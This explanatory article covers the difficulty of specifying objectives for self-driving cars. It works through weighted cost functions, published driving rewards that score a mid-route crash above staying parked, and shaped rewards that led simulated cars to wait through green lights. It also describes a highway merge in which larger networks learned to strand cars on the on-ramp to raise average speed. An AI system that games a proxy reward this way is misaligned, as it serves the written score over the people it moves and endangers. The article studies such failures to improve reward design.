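# Why it is hard to write down a complete objective for a self-driving car

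## What "drive conservatively" asks of a car, and what an engineer can write down

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake. The most advanced ones have nobody at the wheel and already carry paying passengers in several cities. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the company's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver.

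Many times a second, a self-driving car's software scores the car's possible next actions and picks the one with the best score. Someone must decide beforehand what that score measures. Most learner drivers would know roughly what to do if told to "drive conservatively among human drivers", but a computer needs a formula, and what counts as conservative changes from scene to scene. It can mean merging firmly into a gap on a busy on-ramp or waiting a long time behind a school bus. Engineers therefore use simpler formulas as stand-ins, which produce good driving in most scenes and bad driving in some.

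### From sensors to a path

The textbook design splits driving into stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) feed a perception stage, which describes the scene, including details such as a cyclist's position and speed, the lane edges and a red light ahead. A prediction stage estimates where other road users will go over the next few seconds. The planner then compares possible paths for the car and picks one, and a controller turns that path into steering and pedal commands. The cycle repeats a moment later with fresh sensor data.

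*AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024), an engineering post from the self-driving truck company Aurora, describes a planner that proposes a broad set of behaviours, leaving out any that no real truck could carry out. The planner then scores each one, and the truck starts to follow the best. This process repeats many times per second. *FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) treats the same two steps, proposing and ranking, as the common arrangement in research systems.

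Some companies combine the stages. In a pure end-to-end system, a single neural network turns raw camera images into driving commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, on the risks he sees in competitors' growing reliance on such systems. Waymo's own design falls between separate stages and a pure end-to-end system. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), its large model fuses the sensor data, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, and a separate onboard layer checks those trajectories.

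End-to-end research also uses scoring. The learned driver in *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) works from camera images, but it still generates candidate trajectories and rates them on sub-scores such as safety and efficiency. Even a network that outputs one path with no visible ranking has been trained to maximize or minimize some quantity, so engineers still have to choose what to reward, but they specify it in the training run instead of in the car.

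### How the score adds up

The usual score is a weighted sum. Each term measures one quantity, an attribute, and a number in front of it, the weight, sets how much that attribute counts against the others. Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, print a complete example. In words, it reads:

cost = *a* × (distance from the intended path) + *b* × (difference from the intended speed) + *c* × (steering angle) + control effort + collision risk

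The control effort term penalizes acceleration and quick turns of the wheel, with a separate weight for each. The collision risk term is the predicted probability of hitting anyone multiplied by a weight, plus a very large fixed penalty once that probability passes 5%. The planner samples many sequences of steering and pedal commands, simulates where each would take the car, and adds up the penalties along the way. It then averages the sequences, giving the most weight to those with the lowest totals, carries out only the first command of the averaged sequence, and repeats the process.

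A formula of this kind is a cost function, and the planner tries to make its total small. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error on a numerical signal, usually use a reward function, whose total the software tries to make large. The two differ only by a minus sign, as *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out. The sum of the rewards over a whole drive is the return. A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action, and training searches for the policy with the highest average return. "Objective" is the general word for whatever a system is built or trained to maximize or minimize.

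Much depends on the weights, which have to convert between unlike things, such as metres of drift from the lane and units of collision probability. There is no standard rate for this conversion. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, notes that engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and calls the resulting sum "pragmatic, not normative", meaning that it is not offered as a defensible judgement about who should bear which risk. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had adjusted weights or attributes by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues write that engineers usually leave the weights fixed once the car is on the road, so the planner cannot adapt them to the scene.

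Knox and colleagues suggest that pricing everything in money could solve the unit problem. The US Department of Transportation already does this for small changes in the risk of death, using a value of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. This would give the exchange rates a public basis, but someone would still have to put a dollar value on frightening a passenger or blocking an ambulance.

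### Several things that "conservative" could measure

In a planner with weights, "drive conservatively" becomes a setting. *PlannerForge* (2026), a framework for testing research planners, offers five presets called Default, Comfort, Balanced, Sporty and Safety. One of the planners it works with, Frenetix, has thirteen named weights, including acceleration, lane-centre offset and distance to obstacles. The Safety preset sets the weights on obstacles and on other road users' predicted movements to their maximum, so caution here means keeping well away from obstacles and from where other road users are likely to go.

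"Drive conservatively" can be read in several ways. It might mean going slowly, leaving long gaps, seldom braking hard, obeying every traffic law or having few crashes. An engineer can measure each of these, but improving one can make another worse.

Slow vehicles were overrepresented in crashes on rural Florida highways with a maximum limit of 70 mph and a minimum of 40. Muchuruza and Mussa (2005), in *Operational and Safety Evaluation of Freeways with Posted Minimum Speed Limit*, recorded more than 350,000 vehicles on these highways, and only 0.14% were travelling below 40 mph. Among vehicles that crashed on the same stretches over four years, the share was about 9%, some sixty times as large.

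The comparison is rough. It covers only 169 crashes, and the police estimated the speeds afterwards from skid marks and damage. A vehicle may also have been slow because its driver had already met trouble. The traffic speeds were measured on dry weekdays, while the crashes cover four whole years. Later work on country roads in South Australia found that drivers slower than the traffic had a lower risk of a casualty crash, so the size of the effect is open to doubt. The mechanism is less doubtful. When one car does 40 on those Florida roads, where the average was 73, many drivers have to brake behind it, change lanes and overtake.

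In the same data, strict legality conflicts with keeping pace with traffic. More than half of the Florida vehicles exceeded the 70 mph limit, so a car that never did would be slower than most of the vehicles around it. Xiong and colleagues mention that a driver may also have reason to exceed the limit briefly while overtaking. Legality is also hard to measure. Knox and colleagues tried to define it through the penalties for breaking the law, but those include fines, hours lost in court and time in prison, and there is no obvious way to add them together.

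Passengers dislike hard stops, and Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found two published rewards that penalise them. The review notes that this penalty may work against safety, since a hard stop is sometimes the only way to prevent a crash.

Of the things "drive conservatively" could mean, having few crashes is closest to what people care about. But crashes are rare, and by the time one happens it is too late to correct the driving that led to it. In the simplest published form of this objective, the car receives a penalty when it hits something and nothing otherwise. A drive full of near misses then scores as well as a careful one, and Abouelazm and colleagues add that a scrape at walking pace receives the same penalty as striking a pedestrian at speed. Many designers therefore reward something they can measure at every moment,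 such as the distance to the nearest car or the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed course or speed.

### Stand-ins, and what happens under pressure

Time to collision is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people want that agrees with it in some situations and not in others. Proxies are unavoidable in driving and often work well, but they become risky when optimised hard. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) quotes the standard formulation of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It gives the example of a boat-racing game in which the software earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats, without finishing the race. Scoring well on the written reward in a way its designers did not want is called reward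 hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the self-driving car as an example of a goal that nobody can write down perfectly, and it precisely defines proxy rewards and reward hacking. Both definitions start from a base policy, some ordinary way of behaving that the designer has in mind. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. This requirement rules out objectives that were never sensible to begin with. Reward hacking occurs when software optimises the proxy and earns less true reward than the base policy would have.

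Long gaps fit the definition. Human drivers who leave more room are generally more careful, so gap length is a fair proxy for care. But software whose only objective was to lengthen gaps would do best by keeping the car in the garage. Engineers therefore always add a term for delay or progress, and the car's behavior then depends on how the two terms are weighted.

### One weight, two scenes

Suppose an engineer writes this cost, with numbers invented for illustration:

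cost = seconds of delay + *w* × (seconds by which the gap to the nearest road user falls short of 3)

The car is on an on-ramp beside dense traffic. If it goes now, its gap to the nearest vehicle will be 1.5 seconds, which is 1.5 seconds short of the full 3-second gap, so the penalty for going is 1.5*w*. If it waits for a full gap, it loses 6 seconds, so the penalty for waiting is 6. Human drivers accept 1.5-second gaps in heavy traffic all the time, and a car that stops on a ramp endangers the cars behind it, so the car should go. The planner will go only if 1.5*w* is less than 6, which means that *w* must be below 4.

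Later the same car comes up to a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing. Real robotaxis have got this situation wrong. Passing would again leave a gap of 1.5 seconds to the nearest road user, for a penalty of 1.5*w*. Waiting for the children to cross takes 45 seconds. Waiting is right here, but the planner will wait only if 1.5*w* is more than 45, so *w* must be above 30.

| Weight *w* | Merge: cost of going / waiting | Bus: cost of passing / waiting | What the car does |
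|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 / 6 | 4.5 / 45 | merges; passes the bus |
| 10 | 15 / 6 | 15 / 45 | sits on the ramp; passes the bus |
| 40 | 60 / 6 | 60 / 45 | sits on the ramp; waits for the bus |

The weight is the number of seconds of delay the car will accept to regain one second of gap. It should be low on the ramp and high at the bus, but the formula doesn't distinguish between the two scenes. No single weight gives the right behaviour in both, and a compromise is the worst choice because every weight between 4 and 30 fails in both.

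The engineer can fix this by adding a penalty *B* for passing a bus that has stopped with its lights flashing. With *w* at 3, the total penalty for passing is now 4.5 + *B*, and any *B* above 40.5 keeps the car from passing without affecting the merge. Alternatively, *w* itself can depend on the scene. Knox and colleagues observe that a single reward function can serve many contexts if the context is one of its inputs, and Aurora takes this approach. Its ranking function, which Bagnell says the company fits to expert human driving, takes the surrounding scene and a candidate trajectory as inputs, while a few fixed rules cover rare events such as wrong-way traffic. The example therefore doesn't prove that a correct objective cannot exist, since a function of the whole scene can express the right choice both at the bus and at the merge.

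If *B* is 50, the car will wait 45 seconds for the children. But when a child in a wheelchair needs a full minute to board, the penalty is 60 for waiting and 54.5 for passing, so the car passes. If *B* is 10,000, the car stays behind a broken-down bus even when a police officer waves it through. Each fix requires someone to have thought of the next situation. Hendrycks and colleagues list similar exceptions for stop signs, which a driver should disregard when they are on an open gate, on a shirt, or held upside down by a traffic officer.

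Engineers do write out the contexts when there are only a few. *Driving Context-guided Model Predictive Planning and Control for Autonomous Car Racing* (2026) describes a race car that changes its cost weights as it moves between five contexts: nominal driving, switching lines, overtaking, leaving the track and oversteer. Oversteer, the most dangerous, can interrupt any of the others. City driving has no comparably short list, because it includes situations that don't arise on a race track, such as encountering a school bus. Abouelazm and colleagues report that some driving rewards do change with particular features of the scene, but that the conditions multiply as the setting becomes more realistic. None of the rewards they reviewed adapted to the driving context in a general way. They recommend "reward machines", which give each context its own reward and define when to move from one to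 the next, but acknowledge that someone still has to define the contexts and transitions.

The gap may also be a poor attribute to use. If the objective used expected injury instead, a hidden child would count for more than a dented bumper, and one weight might work for both scenes. This would help a good deal, but it would not cover the legal duty to wait when no child is near, and the engineer would still have to decide how to weigh injury against seconds of delay.

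Wang also worries that weighted sums always produce an answer. At *w* = 4, the two options on the ramp tie at a cost of 6. If the wait were a tenth of a second shorter, the tie would break. A person torn between two very different kinds of options often stays torn after such a small improvement, and takes that as a reason to think further or ask somebody. The planner can only rank options as better, worse or equal, so it cannot flag the scenes in which its engineers would have hesitated.

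### When the objective is to blame

A self-driving car might pass a stopped school bus for several reasons. Perception may have failed because a branch hid the flashing lights from the cameras. Prediction may have failed because the software detected the bus and the child on the kerb but forecast that the child would stand still. Or the planner may never have generated a path that ended in a stop, so it could not select one.

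A specification failure is bad behaviour that would remain if the car perceived and predicted everything correctly and optimised its objective perfectly. The illegal pass, with *w* at 3 and no term for buses, is a specification failure, and better cameras would not prevent it. Some cases are mixed. An engineer who distrusts the predictions may raise the weight on gaps to compensate, and the car will then be too timid wherever the predictions are good.

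Applying the test to a real incident requires knowing the car's objective, and companies rarely publish theirs. An outsider can often establish what a car did but can only guess at the objective behind it. Waymo says that its software learns in simulation by "receiving rewards or penalties based on its actions", but does not list them. The company also uses an automated critic that looks for faults in safety, legality, smoothness and the feel of the braking, but does not say how it weighs these against each other. Bagnell explains how Aurora learns its reward but gives no formula.

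Academic papers are more open, though less than one might expect. Knox and colleagues examined ten closely and found that only one fully described its reward function and related settings. They had to write to the authors about the other nine.

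## Published driving rewards that prefer a crash to staying parked

Once Knox and colleagues had the missing details, they could calculate how many points each reward function gives a particular drive. They picked three drives that almost anyone would rank the same way. In the best, the car reaches its destination; in the next, it never leaves its parking space; and in the worst, it drives well for half the route and then crashes. They could do the calculation for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of those nine, the crash earned more points than staying parked. The tenth paper used a simulation in which collisions appear to be impossible.

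This comparison is one of eight checks the team wrote for reward functions. In the 2023 journal version, failing any of the first five reveals a flaw: the reward guides the car's behaviour instead of measuring results, ranks two drives in the wrong order, makes too much risk worthwhile, contains a loophole that a learner can exploit, or leaves out something that matters. Failing one of the other three is only a warning that two attributes may measure the same thing, that the designers may have tuned the reward by watching the learner, or that the published description may be incomplete. The full survey covered 19 papers, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that the team found at the leading robotics and machine learning venues.

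### The CARLA reward, term by term

CARLA is an open-source simulator of city driving, with traffic, pedestrians and changing weather. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, introduced it and used it to compare three kinds of driving software, one of which learned by reinforcement. At every step that learner received

reward = 1000 × Δ*d* + 0.05 × Δ*v* − 0.00002 × Δ*c* − 2 × Δ*s* − 2 × Δ*o*

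where Δ means the change since the previous step. The attributes are progress towards the destination in kilometres (*d*), speed in km/h (*v*), collision damage (*c*), the share of the car that is on the pavement (*s*) and the share that is in the opposite lane (*o*).

Knox and colleagues applied the formula to a 1 km trip with a final speed of 60 km/h. For the crash, they assumed the car swerves fully into the opposite lane and is totaled, which they counted as a damage of 1.

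| Attribute | Arrives | Crashes halfway | Stays parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 1000 | 500 | 0 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Collision damage | 0 | −0.00002 | 0 |
| On the pavement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In the opposite lane | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| **Return** | **1003** | **501** | **0** |

Wrecking the car costs two hundred-thousandths of a point, which is less than the car earns by moving forward a tenth of a millimetre.

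Dosovitskiy and colleagues don't give the damage scale, and they mention a "large negative reward" for hitting pedestrians, which hardly fits a scale from 0 to 1. But the scale has little effect on the ranking, because the crash would score below the parked car only if the damage reading exceeded 25 million. If the simulator recorded the physical impulse of the impact, a 1,500 kg car stopped dead from 60 km/h would register about 25,000 and lose half a point.

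In traffic, in the town where it had trained, the car that learned from this reward completed 7% of its trips and hit another vehicle every 0.58 km on average. A conventional design with separate stages completed 77%, and a network that imitated recorded driving completed 83%. Most of the first car's crashes were failures to learn rather than specification failures. It completed only 14% of comparable trips even on empty streets, and a car that optimised this reward perfectly would arrive and collect 1003 points. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suspected the learning method, which is sensitive to settings that were impractical for them to tune.

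Most of the shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined closely came from papers that reported measures such as success rate but not the return, so a reader can't tell whether a car crashed because it had learned poorly or because crashing earned a high return.

### The other eight rewards

The same three drives give these returns for all nine rewards. Speed in the last row is in metres per second.

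| Task | Points lost in a collision | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City streets, the 2017 CARLA reward | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City streets, after imitating human drivers | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City streets, learner choosing manoeuvres | 50 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| City streets, from camera images | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| A roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
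| Overtaking on a highway | 10 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| A racing video game | none | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| A junction with clear views | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (LeTS-Drive) | 1000 × (speed² + 0.5) | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

Only the last two rows rank the drives correctly. In the others, a car gains points continuously for speed or progress, and over half a trip these add up to far more than the one-off penalty for a collision. At the roundabout, half the route earns about 600 points and a collision subtracts 10. Knox and colleagues add that nobody should judge the racing game by the standards of a public road. Without it, six of the remaining eight rewards rank the drives incorrectly.

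These returns depend on assumptions about trip length, speed and time limits that the team often had to supply. But the gaps between the returns are so wide that reasonable changes to the assumptions would not close them.

The roundabout reward can also favour a crash when the car is stuck, because it takes away one point for every second that passes and a collision ends the drive. A car trapped behind a broken-down lorry would lose fewer points by driving into it than by waiting much more than ten seconds. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the same problem in rewards that penalise elapsed time, where a long enough wait loses more points than a crash.

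### How often a reward lets the car crash

No real driver can promise to arrive safely. A person who sets out in heavy snow accepts some chance of a crash in return for getting there, and at some level of danger decides to stay at home. A reward function implies a level of this kind too, and Knox and colleagues calculate it from the same three returns. They look for the probability *p* of a safe arrival at which driving and staying parked score equally well:

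return(parked) = *p* × return(arrival) + (1 − *p*) × return(crash)

Below this indifference point, a car scores better by staying where it is. Above it, driving scores better.

For the seven rewards with the wrong order there is no such point, because driving beats parking even if every trip ends in a crash. The strictest of the nine belongs to LeTS-Drive, a system that learned to drive through crowds on maps 40 metres across. It loses 0.1 points for each tenth of a second and 0.1 for each step in which it accelerates or brakes. Hitting a pedestrian or an obstacle costs 1000 × (speed² + 0.5), so a fast impact is much worse than a slow one. Arriving takes about 30 seconds and scores −31.4, while standing still until the two-minute limit scores −120. The printed calculation gives the crash −515.71 by leaving out the squared speed, but the reward as defined gives about −2,342, and that is the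 value behind the published result:

*p* = (−120 + 2,342) / (−31.4 + 2,342) ≈ 0.96

At this value, the car makes about 25 successful trips for each one that ends in a crash. If each trip is 0.04 km and the crash happens halfway through, the car drives roughly 1 km per collision. The same method gives 0.11 km for the junction with clear views.

Knox and colleagues compared these numbers with an estimated crash rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US. They took the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group, the highest of any, and multiplied it by 37 to account for a blood alcohol level above the legal limit. Under the LeTS-Drive reward, driving would still score higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as this estimate.

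The comparison somewhat favours the human drivers, because police reports omit many small bumps while a simulator counts every contact, and a kilometre through a dense crowd offers more chances to hit somebody than a kilometre of ordinary road. Neither difference is likely to explain a factor of 2,000.

The result also depends on the simulation's time limit, which has nothing to do with safety. The parked car scores −120 because the simulation stops after two minutes. With a ten-minute limit it would score −600, and the indifference point would drop from 1 km per collision to about 140 metres. An engineer who made this change to suit the computing budget would probably not notice that the car could now have about seven times as many collisions per kilometre and still score as well as if it had stayed parked.

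### Why designers do not just raise the penalty

The obvious fix is a bigger penalty for crashing. Suppose an engineer wants the CARLA reward to favour driving only when the car can cover a million kilometres per collision. On 1 km trips, that means almost a million successful trips for each crash. Each successful trip is worth 1003 points and staying parked is worth zero, so the crash penalty has to cancel about a million times 1003 points, or roughly one billion. That is about fifty trillion times the original weight.

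Under this new reward, a beginner that crashes on every second trip has an average return of about minus 500 million, far worse than if it didn't move. After a lot of practice it might crash only once in a thousand trips, but its average return would still be about minus one million. A safer driver always scores higher than a more dangerous one, but standing still scores higher than either until the car is extremely good. Standing still is also much easier to learn. A learner that settles on standing still no longer crashes, but it also stops gathering experience and may never find out that careful driving would have scored more.

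Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and note that such a learner has correctly learned that it is not yet safe enough to drive. But they argue against keeping the penalty low permanently, because a weight that suits a beginner is far too lenient for an expert. They suggest starting with a car that already drives reasonably well, for instance one trained to imitate human drivers, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value.

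*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier reward with the opposite flaw. It penalised only collisions and leaving the road, so a parked car would earn the best possible score in traffic that reacts to it. The learner trained on this reward drove anyway, because it was also imitating human drivers and because the other vehicles replayed recorded movements, so they ran into any car that stood still.

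### Extra points for good habits

A learner that gets points only on arrival has no feedback on which of its thousands of small wheel and pedal movements helped. Designers therefore often add points for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, which is called reward shaping. Of the 19 papers that Knox and colleagues surveyed, 13 did this. Four took away points for drifting from the centre of the lane. Others penalised changing lanes, turning the wheel at all, or having the turn signal on, and one gave points for overtaking.

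None of these habits is good in every scene. A penalty for changing lanes also penalizes a car that moves over to give an erratic driver more room, and a reward for staying central discourages a car from steering around a parked car's opening door. In the racing game, the designers reported that their car did not take the best line, partly because it always tried to stay in the middle of the track.

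Fuel consumption can also conflict with safety, since accelerating out of danger burns fuel. But people want to save fuel, so if the weights are set correctly, giving up a little of one for more of the other improves the drive overall. Nobody wants lane-centring for its own sake, so a car that earns more reward for it at the expense of safety makes the drive worse. Knox and colleagues use this difference to separate shaping, such as a reward for lane-centring, from genuine attributes, such as fuel consumption, though they admit that the distinction is sometimes a matter of judgement.

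Shaping can go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. Jaeger and colleagues retrained a popular CARLA driver called Roach, whose reward compares the car's speed, position and direction at each step with targets from a rule-based planner. At a red light the target speed is zero, so a stationary car earns full points for speed. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some cars learned to wait through the green for the next red, which earned points steadily with no risk of a collision. Many stopped doing this later in training, but they still slowed down as they approached a green light, presumably because this made them more likely to arrive as it turned red.

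The targets caused a second problem. The planner changed lanes at fixed places on the map regardless of traffic, and training ended the drive if the car strayed 3.5 metres from the planned lane. On a busy multi-lane road, the car had to stop at an arbitrary spot and wait for a gap, or force its way across. It often forced its way across and collided.

Some ways of shaping a reward provably leave the best policy unchanged. The best known gives points for the change in some measure of the car's situation, so the car loses whatever it gained by entering a favourable position when it leaves. None of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail came with this guarantee, and none of the papers specified which part of the reward was shaping and which was the real goal.

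The CARLA reward applies the same form to something its designers do want to prevent, driving on the pavement. A car loses 2 points when it mounts the pavement and gets them back when it returns to the road. Apart from the small discount that learners usually apply to later rewards, the car gets no net penalty for driving half a kilometre among pedestrians, provided that it hits nobody and returns to the road before the episode ends.

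### Tuning until the car looks right

All eight teams that described their design process used trial and error, which does catch blatant failures. Knox and colleagues found no published driving reward with a catastrophic loophole, such as one that lets a car collect progress points by circling forever. They suspect that designers noticed such behaviour and adjusted the reward to stop it.

Designers can easily miss a reward that favours a crash over parking in this process, because they judge the reward by how the car behaves. If the car usually reaches its destination, nothing prompts them to calculate what a crash would have earned. They may even lower the crash penalty, since that is the quickest way to get the car moving when a high penalty makes it stay parked.

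Weights that suit one set of test roads may also fail on others. After choosing a reward, a team will often train for much longer than it did during tuning, and the stronger learner may find loopholes that the weaker one missed. Comparisons between learning methods are also biased, because the reward already fits the method used to tune it.

Knox and colleagues accept some tuning. They see no harm in adjusting a shaping term that designers have kept separate from the true reward. They also approve of tuning when designers learn from a car's behaviour that they had misunderstood their own goal. For example, a team that watches its car brake smoothly but alarmingly late may realise that it cares about how safe passengers feel.

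### Putting a price on everything

Designers choose reward weights by trial and error partly because they have no common unit for comparing outcomes. Knox and colleagues propose using money as that unit, so that designers would have no weights to tune. Their reward would add up the expected change in profit for everyone a drive affects, using what people are willing to pay for outcomes that have no market price.

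A rough calculation shows how this would work for deaths. The US government values a statistical life at $11.6 million. If a 1 km ride were worth $2 more to the passenger than it costs to provide (an illustrative figure), and death were the only harm, driving would be better than parking as long as the car killed fewer than one person per 5.8 million km. That threshold is far stricter than any of the nine published rewards. It is still much too lax by the usual standard, because it would allow a robotaxi to be around twenty times as deadly as human drivers in the United States, who cover well over 100 million km per death.

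Prices solve the problem of units, but the comparison with staying parked is a weak test. People generally expect a self-driving car to be at least as safe as the driver it replaces, and adding up the costs and benefits of each ride does not guarantee that. Willingness to pay also rises with income, so a designer would have to decide whether richer neighbourhoods should get more careful cars.

The designer would also still have to choose the right attributes to reward or penalize. Knox and colleagues show that even progress is harder to define than it looks. Suppose one taxi service always drops its passengers exactly halfway, and another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both make the same average progress, but the researchers would much rather use the second. The value of a drop-off point also depends on why the passenger is travelling. A late arrival at a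 pharmacy matters more to someone who needs medicine urgently than to someone buying a snack.

### Simpler rewards and much more training

By 2024 the field had not settled on better rewards. Abouelazm and colleagues found no industry standard that defined safe driving in a form a reward could use. Nine of the publications they reviewed left out comfort, and several used rewards that favored speed or distance even when the car was heading away from its destination.

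Jaeger and colleagues took a different approach in 2025. They dropped most of the terms and trained for longer. Their system, CaRL, trains in the CARLA simulator with this reward:

reward = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × (penalty factors) − *T*

Each penalty factor is 1 while the car follows a rule and falls below 1 while the car breaks it, for example by speeding. A collision ends the drive, so the car loses all the progress it could still have made, and *T* subtracts one more point. The car can get only 100 points from a route, so it gains nothing by waiting at green lights.

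Earlier researchers had found that rewards this simple gave a learner too little guidance in traffic, and Jaeger and colleagues at first found the same. The benchmark's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. When each update to the network used 256 simulated moments, cars trained with Roach's shaped reward scored 34 and those trained with the simple one scored 21. With 1,024 moments per update, the simple reward's score rose to 38 and the shaped reward's fell to 2. On many routes the car with the shaped reward had stopped driving, because a stationary car still rated well on position and direction.

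Large updates allowed CaRL's training to run on many simulators at once, and it eventually used 300 million simulated moments, thirty times more than earlier work. The final car scored 64, compared with 22 for the original Roach and 73 for a set of hand-written rules that had advance information about the type of hazard. CaRL's collision rate was 0.36 with vehicles and 0.01 with pedestrians, compared with 2.42 and 0.45 for Roach.

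Yet this reward fails the same check as the CARLA reward of 2017. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 points minus 1, while a parked car earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept *T* small to avoid punishing a beginner for setting off. They argue that the best possible score still requires a complete trip with no infractions, so a learner that gets close to it will rarely crash. The results support this argument, at least in a simulator that gives the car the exact position of everything around it. The results also make the check less reliable as a forecast of how a trained car will drive.

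The check matters more when every choice carries some risk, such as when turning across traffic with a poor view. The car then has to weigh a delay against a small chance of a collision, and the reward determines how much risk is worth taking to avoid the delay. Under CaRL's reward, if all points count equally, a car loses 101 points for a crash at the start of a route but only 6 for a crash with 5% of the route left. A car that followed this reward exactly would therefore have reason to take more risks as it neared its destination. The penalty is also the same for hitting a pedestrian as for hitting a lamp post.

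### Choosing the weights after training

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) scaled up training much further. Its simulator, GIGAFLOW, fills the streets with copies of the same learner, which practise against each other. Jaeger and colleagues report that training used a trillion samples and varied the reward weights at random between simulated drivers. The network receives these reward weights as an input and learns to adjust its driving to them, so engineers can make the same network drive boldly or timidly by choosing the weights after training.

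Cars trained by self-play seem to crash less when they train on more maps, even if the reward stays the same. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), cars that had trained on 10 maps collided in 46.6% of tests in traffic driven by a standard car-following model, and cars that had trained on 50,000 maps collided in 7.6%. Adding half an hour of recorded human driving also cut at-fault collisions from 28.9% to 16.8% among cars that trained on 100 maps.

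These results answer part of the criticism. Many crashes in the older papers came from weak learners, and a stronger learner avoids them even when the reward is crude. Scale does less to settle how much risk a car should take. *SPACeR* (2025) credits GIGAFLOW with robust driving but warns that cars trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. A car that has practised only against copies of itself has not needed to behave as human drivers expect.

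GIGAFLOW postpones the choice of weights until after training, which lets engineers try a setting in minutes and see how the car drives without retraining it. But this is still tuning by trial and error, and Knox and colleagues point out that most of their checks apply just as well to weights chosen this way.

Engineers who tune in this way also need a target, which in research is usually a benchmark score. The CARLA driving score, like these rewards, can favor a crash over a safe stop. A typical infraction multiplies the score by about 0.65, so a car that hits something and then finishes its route would score about 65, while one that stops safely halfway scores 50.

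## A highway merge rewarded for average speed, and ways to repair a written reward

Most of the faults described so far can be found by calculation on paper. But a reward can rank ordinary drives sensibly and fail only once software becomes good at maximising it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a simulated highway merge where this happened.

### What the larger networks did on the ramp

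Simulated human-driven cars fill the highway. Each follows a standard formula for human driving, going as fast as it can and slowing when it gets too close to the car in front. A small group of self-driving cars has to merge from an on-ramp. A single policy sets the acceleration of every car in the group, based on the position and speed of each one and of the cars directly ahead of and behind it.

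The true goal is short journeys for everybody, but the policy earns its reward for the average speed of all vehicles. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, reuse the task and give the weights:

true reward = commute-time term + acceleration term + 0.1 × headway term

written reward = average-speed term + acceleration term + 0.1 × headway term

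Headway is the gap to the car in front. Only the first term differs.

Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of many sizes on the written reward and then scored them on the true one. The small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. The large ones stopped their cars on the ramp. Highway drivers no longer had to brake, so the average speed rose, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck. As the networks grew, their score on the written reward rose and their true score fell, with a sudden drop at the size where the cars stopped merging. One of the researchers labelled the trained policies by their true scores, and 7 of the 23 with a clear label were "problematic".

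Laidlaw and colleagues later ran the same merge and published the true scores, here in thousands and as medians of five training runs:

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Human-like driving | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed | −57.38 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

By the true measure, training on average speed made the cars about 25 times worse than if they had simply driven like people.

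### Why the two measures separate

An example with invented numbers shows why blocking the ramp earns more reward. Twenty cars are on the highway and two are on the ramp, each with 1.5 km to go. If the two merge, every car travels at 25 metres per second. If they stay stopped on the ramp, the other twenty travel at 30. The average speed across all 22 cars is 25 metres per second with merging and 27.3 without it.

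Comparing total journey times reverses the result. With merging, 22 cars take 60 seconds each, or 1,320 seconds in total. With a blocked ramp, the highway cars take 1,000 seconds in total, but the two stranded cars add two seconds for every second they wait. After 160 seconds, blocking is worse than merging, and the gap keeps growing while the ramp stays blocked.

Speed can't fall below zero, so a stopped car can lower the average speed only by its own small share, even though its journey time can grow without limit. With these speeds, blocking raises the average whenever highway cars outnumber ramp cars by more than five to one.

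Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so in ordinary traffic a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. Laidlaw and colleagues confirmed this correlation for moments sampled from human-like driving. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between the two scores over whole runs of their own trained policies. Both results can be right because the correlation depends on how the cars are driven. An engineer who checked average speed against recorded traffic would conclude that it was a good proxy, because the recordings would contain no car that parks on the ramp.

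Parking takes no driving skill, so the small networks presumably could have carried out the strategy but failed to discover it. In the traffic simulations, letting the policy set acceleration more finely also lowered the true score, while the score for speed stayed about the same.

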